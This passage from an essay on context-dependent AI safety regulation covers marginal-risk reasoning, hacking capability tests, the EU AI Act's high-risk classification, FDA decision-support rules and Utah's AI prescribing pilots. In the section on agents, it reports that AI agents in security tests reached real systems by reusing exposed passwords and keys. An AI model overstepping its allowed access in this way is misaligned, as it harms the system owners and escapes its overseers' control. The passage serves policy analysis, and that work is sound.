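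Their central argument is that AI researchers recommend safety cases because the method has a record in dangerous industries, but can't rely on that record if they drop the techniques behind it. This is right, but the record comes from reactors and aircraft with known operating conditions, so even a faithful copy of the method might work less well for a model that anyone can use for anything.

Safety engineers also disagree on some lessons. McDermid and colleagues, including Ibrahim Habli, thought there might be "considerable merit" in having testers present a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues, also including Habli, reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

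### Four hard cases

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in nearly any public setting. A defence laboratory might use them safely, so context matters in principle, but a public chatbot's developer can decide whether to provide them without knowing who is asking. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask would carry out an attack, and an attack does 10 million times as much harm as an honest reader gains from the answer. If an attacker would succeed with the answer and fail without it, the expected harm is about 100 times the benefit. If the answer raises an attacker's chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm is about a tenth of the benefit.

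The main question is therefore how much risk the answer adds, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. Someone who thinks the two estimates are equally likely should still refuse, because the high one dominates the average. O'Keefe's view fits this case well, and the developer can give the laboratory separate access after verifying its identity. But Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that refusing the final recipe does not stop a terrorist from asking ordinary chemistry questions.

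Those ordinary questions are a harder problem. A person might ask one day how to write a friendly invoice reminder, and on another how to register a web address that resembles a bank's. Each request has innocent uses, so a model that receives them separately has no reason to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think reviewing an account's history, which may contain hundreds of requests, is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. OpenAI has moved in this direction by monitoring high-risk users across several conversations. A fraudster can still divide the work among accounts or companies, and then only the bank or the victim's email filter is likely to catch the fraud. This case favours defences outside the model, although the developer has to run some of them.

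Agents weaken the premise that models lack context. An agent with memory and a browser can open the page linked in a phishing email, and may know more about the task than any chatbot did in 2024. But it can't always tell whether what it sees is true. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Anthropic had wrongly told its model that it was in a simulation, so more information of that kind would have made matters worse.

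Developers could help prevent harm by training an agent to stop when it sees conflicting signs about whether its setting is real, for instance when a supposed simulation contains a real company's website. They can also cut a test off from the internet, as Anthropic has done, which works even if the agent misreads every sign. Agents that work on the open web can't have that barrier, so their safety depends more on their own caution.

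The last case is a model that its developer lets anyone download. The developer can't see who uses it or how, and can't stop them from removing its safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributes the attacks' low cost largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, which means much of the defence is ordinary security work by the victims.

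That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about where to put defences. But it also makes testing the model more important, because release is the last decision the developer controls. The less developers know about the settings in which a model will be used, the more they need a verdict on its safety and the harder that verdict is to justify.

### What a hacking test measures

Capability tests may seem to avoid the problem, because they measure only what a model can do. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started from a connected computer with no login details and had to take control of the company's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed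 run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions the institute attached to this finding. The direction of each condition's effect is partly a matter of judgement.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on an estimate of real-world danger |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their safeguards off | Too high for the public versions, but not for a stolen copy |
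| Nobody responded to the attack | Too high for a company that watches its network |
| One set of Windows protections was off | Too high |
| A router error let the models skip the outer machines | Too high |
| The network had no cloud services, real users or old leftover systems | Unclear, since users and old systems often give attackers a way in |
| The models had no human help, and better tools or a bigger budget might improve the results | Too low |

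The result is still important. All three models faced the same type of network, so these conditions don't easily explain why one failed and two succeeded. The newest model was also cheap to run, with a median cost of $168, and took a median of 15.4 hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had 12 runs. All 12 succeeded, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its success rate in the same conditions is above about 78 per cent.

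GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 per cent on a set of simulated network attacks run by the security company Irregular. The models look nearly equal on this test, whereas AISI's harder network separated them completely. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's finding, because "hardened" can describe networks with different protections.

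A model's tools also affect how much harm it can do. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and steers its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Banning only the top-ranked model would therefore have achieved very little.

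A finding about capability therefore describes a model with certain tools and safeguards reaching a certain goal against certain defences. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability includes some of these conditions. It requires success against "hardened" targets and, for attacks on real-world critical systems, no human intervention. Legal thresholds based on capability need similar detail. These conditions are mostly technical, and a laboratory can write them down and vary them one at a time, but nobody can do that for the circumstances of every person who might ask a chatbot about debt.

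Narayanan and Kapoor recommended using such tests as an early warning, and one of their examples in 2024 was an AI that could carry out a complex cyberattack from start to finish. The UK has more or less followed that advice. The NCSC responded to the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is addressed to all organisations, not only AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier finding that openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection now needs rechecking, because it rests on a comparison with the tools available at the time.

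### Who gets the blame

If safety depends on context, it is reasonable to worry that a developer could blame the user for whatever went wrong. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, the company stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. Researchers use the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

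Dobbe uses the same accident to argue the opposite. The NTSB acknowledged mistakes by both drivers, but it also found that Tesla's design let people stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways the company had warned against. The car also could not recognise a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe concludes that the manufacturer has a duty to keep the driver engaged, and a duty either to detect crossing lorries or to prevent the feature from operating where they might appear. An investigator who had tested only the vision software would have missed the first duty.

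According to the 2025 brief, ordinary users cannot be expected to spot a flaw built into a model, but once people know that the flaw causes problems in use, the developer can foresee them and has to deal with them. By that standard, a chatbot company that knows patients leave out important symptoms cannot blame the next patient who does so.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea of a safe model persists partly because it suits developers, who would be liable only when a model broke its guarantees. They concede that responsibility for misuse is much harder to assign without that idea. They propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse, and they mention the legal principle that the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. They also think developers should pay some of what society spends on adapting, though they know of no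 legal way to require this.

Responsibility can therefore be divided according to who controls what. The developer controls training and release, the company that builds a product controls its warnings and limits, and the user controls some of the rest. But each party may assume another has dealt with the problem, so somebody has to write down who checks each condition and have the power to insist that they do.

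## How the EU AI Act makes intended purpose a test of risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, divides responsibility for an AI system between its provider and its deployer, and makes their heaviest duties depend on what the system is for. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Before selling a system, the provider must decide whether it counts as "high-risk". If it does, both parties take on duties that don't apply to most AI systems.

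The setting can affect how the Act treats emotion recognition software. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), employers may not use software that reads emotions from workers' faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act allows the same software but treats it as high-risk. Both rules apply only to software that infers emotions from biometric data, so they cover software that analyses typing rhythm but not software that analyses the words people type.

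### Purpose and misuse

Article 3 of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Authorities look for that purpose in the instructions, sales materials (including advertisements), public statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, if a company sells a tool for meeting notes and rules out using it to assess staff, a manager who searches the notes to find out who is lazy is misusing the tool, and most providers could foresee this.

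The intended purpose alone decides whether a system is high-risk under the Act's list of uses. Foreseeable misuse matters only once a system is classed as high-risk, when its provider has to manage the risks that misuse creates. The company that sells the note-taking tool has no such duty, however predictable the manager's habit is. A provider can shorten its list of hazards by writing a narrower purpose, much as a manufacturer can by drawing a smaller boundary around its product.

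### Two routes to "high-risk"

Article 6 sets out the classification. In schematic form:

high-risk ⇔ (S and T) or (U and (P or not E))

- **S:** The system is a product under one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one.
- **T:** That product needs an independent check before sale because of risks to health or safety.
- **U:** The intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III.
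- **P:** The system profiles people.
- **E:** At least one of four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies.

The EU AI Act's product-safety route covers lifts, among other products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only serves convenience or efficiency no longer counts, so a program that decides where an empty lift should wait is not a safety component. A program that keeps the doors from closing on somebody is one, because its purpose is to prevent injury. A program that makes the lift brake smoothly also counts if its failure could hurt people, even if the provider intended only comfort. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rules on this route just by describing the software's purpose modestly.

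Like ISO 26262, the "failure or malfunctioning" part of the new definition misses harm that happens without either, as when Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman along the street. The other part would probably cover software like Cruise's, because pulling over after a collision is meant to reduce danger.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, for example, but assessing a company's from its balance sheet is not.

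A provider whose system has a listed use can still exempt it under Article 6(3). The table gives examples from the Commission's draft.

| Exception | A system that could qualify | A system that would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow procedural task** | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| **Improving finished human work** | Tidies the language of a completed promotion report | Proposes a substantially different decision |
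| **Detecting patterns in past decisions** | Audits anonymised hiring records for inconsistencies | Evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics as well |
| **Preparatory task** | Gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommends an outcome for the case |

The system that evaluates recruiters qualifies for none of the four exceptions because it profiles the recruiters. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

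Providers cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a person who approves each output. The European Commission notes that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, and that high-risk systems need human oversight anyway. Providers also cannot avoid the classification by splitting a system into modules that look harmless, because authorities assess the combination, including agents that work together.

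None of these steps measures risk, and the Commission rules out any separate assessment of whether a system is dangerous once the provider has checked the exceptions. Unlike the ratings in ISO 26262, the Act's classification treats software that ranks two applicants for a part-time job the same as software that screens a million people. This method is crude, but a provider can apply it before anyone has used the system, when there are no records of harm.

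### One summariser in several settings

Suppose a company sells software that summarizes long documents. The code is the same in every row below, except that two rows add a score or ranking. The verdicts are based on the Commission's draft, and an authority might disagree with some of them.

| Intended use | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing up team meetings | Not high-risk | Annex III does not list it |
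| Writing up meetings and rating each worker's contribution for the manager | High-risk | It evaluates workers' performance |
| Arranging information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It organises information without judging anyone |
| Summarising applications and ranking the applicants | High-risk | It evaluates candidates and profiles them |
| Summarising published judgments in a public database | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
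| Picking out the key arguments of a hearing for the judge | Probably high-risk | It helps a court interpret facts and law |
| Picking out the same arguments for one side's lawyer | Not high-risk | The lawyer does not act for the court |

The judge and the lawyer could receive the same summary, one that leaves out a witness. The lawyer's opponent has every reason to point out the omission, but it may go unnoticed if the judge relies on the summary. It therefore makes sense for the Act to treat the two differently.

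A small extra function can change whether software used in court counts as high-risk. Software that transcribes a recording of a hearing is not high-risk, even though the transcript may contain errors and become part of the record. Nor is software that searches the transcript for the moment when somebody mentioned a topic. The Commission thinks its conclusion could change if the software starts to select or summarise arguments for the judge. A mistake in a transcript can still decide a case, so the classification depends more on the kind of help the software gives than on the damage an error could do.

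The hardest case is a tool that writes a neutral paragraph about each applicant, with no score. The Commission says that software displaying an "unaltered employment history" may fall outside the high-risk list, but that software producing competence profiles falls inside it if those profiles affect who reaches the shortlist. A summary fits neither description, but it alters a CV by leaving things out, and an applicant whose evening course is omitted may lose an interview. If the provider expects recruiters to read the paragraph instead of the CV, the safer interpretation is that the tool is high-risk.

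### When a customer changes the purpose

If an employer buys an AI system sold for taking meeting notes and sets it up to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

Under Article 25, the duties fall on the party that chose the new setting, but that party may know little about the software. The 2026 amendments therefore require the original provider to help by supplying enough technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

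The Act exempts an original provider from giving this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores this restriction then has all the duties but little of the information it needs to meet them. The exemption is fair to the original provider and should persuade careful employers to buy a different system, but it does not protect people who apply to careless employers.

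The Act is less clear about a recruiter who pastes 40 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. The employer has put the chatbot to a listed use, but it is debatable whether the employer has "modified" the chatbot's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Broad claims and small print

A chatbot's provider may never have stated a specific purpose. Under the general chapter of the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, authorities will deem those uses part of its intended purpose. This makes the system high-risk. The Commission applies this rule particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

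A disclaimer does not help if the provider's marketing contradicts it. For example, a company might forbid using its chatbot for recruitment in its terms of service but publish a customer's story about how quickly the chatbot drew up a shortlist. Under the draft, the company has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

The draft's treatment of marketing follows directly from Article 3, which includes sales materials in its definition of intended purpose. Its treatment of silence has weaker support, because Article 3 distinguishes uses a provider intends from those it can merely foresee, and the draft counts some foreseeable uses as intended if the provider fails to exclude them. A provider could reasonably challenge that in court. But without such a rule, providers could avoid the Act by describing their products vaguely, and chatbot advertising is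 usually vague already.

The rule may have less effect than it seems, because a provider can exclude every listed use in all its materials. Its chatbot would then stay outside the high-risk class even if its abilities were unchanged. Employers who used it for hiring anyway could become providers themselves, with no right to the original provider's help. The draft would still make companies choose between advertising a high-risk use and avoiding responsibility for it.

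These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, although it should have issued the guidelines by 2 February, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so the details could still change.

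### Duties that bring the setting back

Context enters the classification of a system only once, in general terms, but the provider of a high-risk system must then examine it in much more detail. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, then evaluate the risks of both that use and foreseeable misuse. When choosing safeguards, it must consider the knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have, and the context in which the deployer will probably use the system.

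Article 10 extends this to the provider's data, which must reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of use as far as the purpose requires. A provider that trained a model on defendants in one city would therefore have to ask whether the data suit courts in another, much as Selbst and colleagues advise.

The provider must then pass its findings to the deployer. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

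Article 14, on human oversight, is unusual because it names a psychological effect. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the people who oversee a system must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Article 14 also requires that they be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, and override the output or stop the system.

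*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also finds the duty to enable awareness hard to enforce. An inspector can't easily check whether an official keeps automation bias in mind while using a system, even if the manual covers it.

The trials with doctors partly support this criticism. Wrong advice misled even doctors with AI training, while a better display reduced errors, so awareness alone is a weak remedy. But Article 14 also requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible. A strict authority could use this requirement to demand better displays, although the Act does not specify what a good design would look like.

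### Models that have no purpose yet

A language model can go into a tutoring app, a bank's help desk or a hacking tool, so it has no single intended purpose to assess. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, and the Council and the European Parliament added one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities.

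Providers of general-purpose models must usually document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

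Capability is hard to measure, so Article 51 uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb gives the amount for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training text

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above it.

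The Act's threshold for systemic risk departs from the context principle, because a model can cross it before anyone uses it. The main reason is that risk can spread at scale through the products built on a model, which is part of how the Act defines systemic risk. A single flaw could reach a school, a bank and a hospital at once, and probably none of them could retrain the model to remove it. A list of uses also can't cover attacks, because attackers don't declare an intended purpose.

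A developer can calculate compute before release, but it doesn't account for what happens after training, such as the addition of the cheap harness in Booz Allen's hacking test. The Act allows some correction by letting the Commission place a smaller model in the stricter class and letting a provider argue that a larger one does not belong there. The Commission's criteria include how many business users a model has, so context still affects classification through the model's reach.

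The two sets of rules can apply to the same company. A chatbot provider may have to test the underlying model's capabilities and also classify the chatbot by its purpose. If the same company or group makes the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both, which should reduce the risk that problems are missed because two authorities share responsibility.

### New dates and a new place for machinery

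The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for products. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have applied. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including emotion recognition at work |
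| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain AI systems that produce sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties on the product-safety route |

The Act also lets providers keep selling new units of a type and model that was on the market before a cut-off date, without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Under that wording, a hiring tool built for one industry could be used in others and keep its exemption if its software stayed the same. Unchanged software can fail in a new setting, as it did on Ariane 5. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

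Before the amendments, a maker of factory robots would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. The amendments leave the detailed AI requirements to machinery law, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft were already treated similarly, so the Act's detailed duties mostly do not apply directly to a robotaxi.

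This arguably suits the context principle, since people who write rules for machinery know more about presses and robot arms than those who write general AI rules. But the protection now depends on the Commission finishing the new requirements on time, and work on the EU's AI rules has already missed several deadlines.

### Who decides what a system is for?

The Act lets providers classify their own products, although they have a financial reason to choose a lighter class. A provider that claims one of the four exceptions must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The amendments shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register.

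These checks do not cover a system whose provider decides that it has no listed use. The provider does not have to register the system, so an authority may never hear of it. The worst misclassifications are likely to be among these unregistered systems, because a provider that claims an exception has already admitted that its system has a listed use. Authorities would have to find unregistered systems through complaints, advertisements and deployers.

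The newest ban offers a model for closing part of the gap. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it as the ninth prohibited practice. It covers systems intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems intended for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban merely by stating another purpose. The test still depends on context, because the same image is legal with consent. Legislators could apply the test to hiring or credit, but it would burden providers of general chatbots, who can foresee almost any use.

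### Missing uses, costs and delays

A fixed list also misses uses that nobody foresaw. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. The list even leaves out some familiar uses, such as general advice about debt, though it includes credit scoring. Giving a weight-loss plan to a girl recovering from anorexia would not make a general chatbot high-risk, although a chatbot sold for diagnosis could be classed as high-risk through the rules on medical devices.

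An exhaustive list, if the Commission actually keeps it up to date, is better than making every AI system high-risk unless its provider proves otherwise. That default would close these gaps and cover the diet plan, but it would also impose the full set of duties on spam filters and translation apps, and authorities would have less time for the systems that decide who gets a job.

Companies complain that the burden is already too heavy. The European Union's amending regulation acknowledges that the cost of compliance is "heavier than expected", but attributes this to delays with technical standards and national authorities rather than to the duties themselves. The standards are meant to show providers how to comply in practice. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard for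 high-risk systems, on quality management. Some delay to the duties was reasonable, because a company trying to comply on the original date would have had to guess what an authority would accept.

People who think the protections are too weak can point to the same delay. An applicant whom an AI system ranks unfairly in 2026 has to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data. Those laws do not require the provider to test for unfair ranking before selling the system. The amendments also softened the duty to train staff. Employers must now support their workers' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

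That change probably matters less than the postponement. Providers of hiring tools don't have to meet the Act's requirements on testing, instructions and oversight until December 2027. The delay will have been worth it if the missing standards are ready in time for providers to use. If they aren't, companies will face the same uncertainty in 2027, and applicants will have gone without the protection for 16 months.

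## How other regulators decide by use, setting or capability

The EU AI Act classifies most systems by their purpose and general-purpose models by their capability. Legislators elsewhere have tended to base each law on one trigger, such as a product's purpose, where a machine operates, what is happening to the user or how large a model is. The trigger affects how early a regulator can step in and how much it knows when it does.

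### Medical software in the United States

American law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees devices and reviews many of them before sale. Software that analyses a person's retina is a device if it is meant to find signs of disease, but not if it is meant to let them into a building.

The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its labels, its advertising and the way the company sells it. Under FDA regulations since 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors have adopted a new use is not enough on its own to show that the company intends that use. The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter because they count some foreseeable uses as intended unless the provider excludes them.

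A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some software that advises clinicians out of the device category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on where that exclusion ends. The agency revised it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the later version, sets out four conditions, which in schematic form are:

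not a device ⇔ (not I) and M and R and B

- **I:** The software processes a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or sensor, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
- **M:** It works with medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
- **R:** It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
- **B:** It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

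The FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information and a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, though it acknowledges a continuum between the two. Under Condition R, classification also depends on who reads the output. A program that lists asthma treatments for a doctor can stay outside the device rules, but one that gives the same list to a patient is a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software.

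### Time to disagree

The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the last condition, because the professional probably won't have time to check the reasoning. It bases this on automation bias, which it expects to grow when people have to act quickly. The guidance illustrates the distinction with pairs of programs.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees it as a device | What changed |
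|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Urgency and type of data |
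| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings | Type of data |

Each program in the left column may give the doctor a single recommendation. Strictly, this fails condition R, but the agency now tolerates it when only one option is clinically appropriate. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. Critics had complained that the previous version, from 2022, imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The four conditions are law, but the guidance is not binding.

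The FDA is right to treat urgency as a hazard, but doctors who have enough time may not use it well. Flawed advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they had no patients waiting. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data and methods in plain language and flag missing or unexpected inputs. It says developers may "in some cases" need usability tests to find out whether these measures work. Given the trials, it would be reasonable to expect such tests in most cases.

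The examples also leave a wide gap between "the next 24 hours" and "future", so a company whose program predicts heart trouble within a week has to guess which example applies.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than advice to doctors and let software prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal.

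The office's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes limits that work much like an operational design domain:

| Limit | What the pilot allows | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Mild, routine acne | Severe acne |
| Drugs | Low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid | Oral drugs, hormonal treatments, isotretinoin and controlled substances |
| Patients | Adults | Anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and people with organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drugs |

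When a patient falls outside these limits, the software has to stop or pass the case to a person. The office calls these rules "hard stops". They suit the problem because a form can include a question about pregnancy for every patient, which reduces the risk that people will leave out what matters, as many did in Bean's experiment with chatbots. But a photograph of a face can't reveal a pregnancy, so the rule still depends on patients knowing they are pregnant and answering truthfully.

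Physicians check the prescriptions in three stages, but published accounts describe the stages differently. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone, with daily reviews afterwards. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy instead describes a process in which two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. The company can apply for weekly retrospective reviews once physicians and the AI agree in at least 95 per cent of cases, with no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month.

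The office's thresholds are better than a timetable, because a company that misses one cannot advance. They are not as demanding as they look, though. Suppose the software fails to stop one patient in 500 whom it should have stopped. The chance that it gets through 300 cases without such an error is

(1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so a system with this fault would pass more often than not. In the last stage, up to nine in ten prescriptions may get no routine review, and the office relies on other ways of catching errors. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the autonomous service and brings back full human review.

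Every prescription also carries the name and licence of a physician. This gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but in the last stage that physician may never have seen the prescription. To avoid making the physician a "moral crumple zone", the office requires the company to insure itself against harm from the AI's decisions and forbids it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

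Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device under federal law and whether it needed the FDA's permission. Under the FDA's guidance, it probably is a device, because it chooses treatments partly from pictures of the patient's face, and the FDA counts images taken for dermatology as medical images. The software therefore fails condition I, regardless of urgency or review.

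### Results from an earlier pilot

The company Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations in real cases, but the pilot is too new to have published results. There is more evidence from Doctronic, whose AI has handled prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

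Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with those recommendations 91 per cent of the time. At those rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 of the 720 renewals recommended for every 1,000 requests. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. About three months into the pilot, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but acknowledged that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Physicians were still approving every renewal at that point, so the record provides little evidence of how safe the AI would be without them.

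ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt to the programme, and that the board's head learned of it from the news. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

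The college has a good point, because an agreement rate counts a dispute over the strength of a cream the same as a missed danger. Automation bias can also raise the rate if physicians see the AI's recommendation before forming a view. Doctronic addressed the first problem by grading each disagreement for risk, and the cases it reported ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Addressing the second would require physicians to decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer.

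The state has since corrected one weakness. Doctronic could originally advance to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so renewing only blood pressure pills might have qualified it to renew antidepressants unsupervised. It now needs 250 within each group of drugs. The office has also removed two drugs from the list, and the medical board has a working group that comments on new proposals. An advantage of a small, temporary permission is that a regulator can change the terms while few people are exposed.

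Federal regulators have mostly not intervened in Doctronic's prescription renewals. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the renewals meet the FDA's definition of a device. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. States traditionally license clinicians and the FDA oversees devices, so a machine that does a clinician's job can end up regulated by neither.

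### Roads and conditions

Regulators can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only in particular settings. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if a feature can drive it safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government assesses this for stated locations and circumstances. An authorisation might therefore cover motorways in dry weather but not village streets, where the same car would need a human driver.

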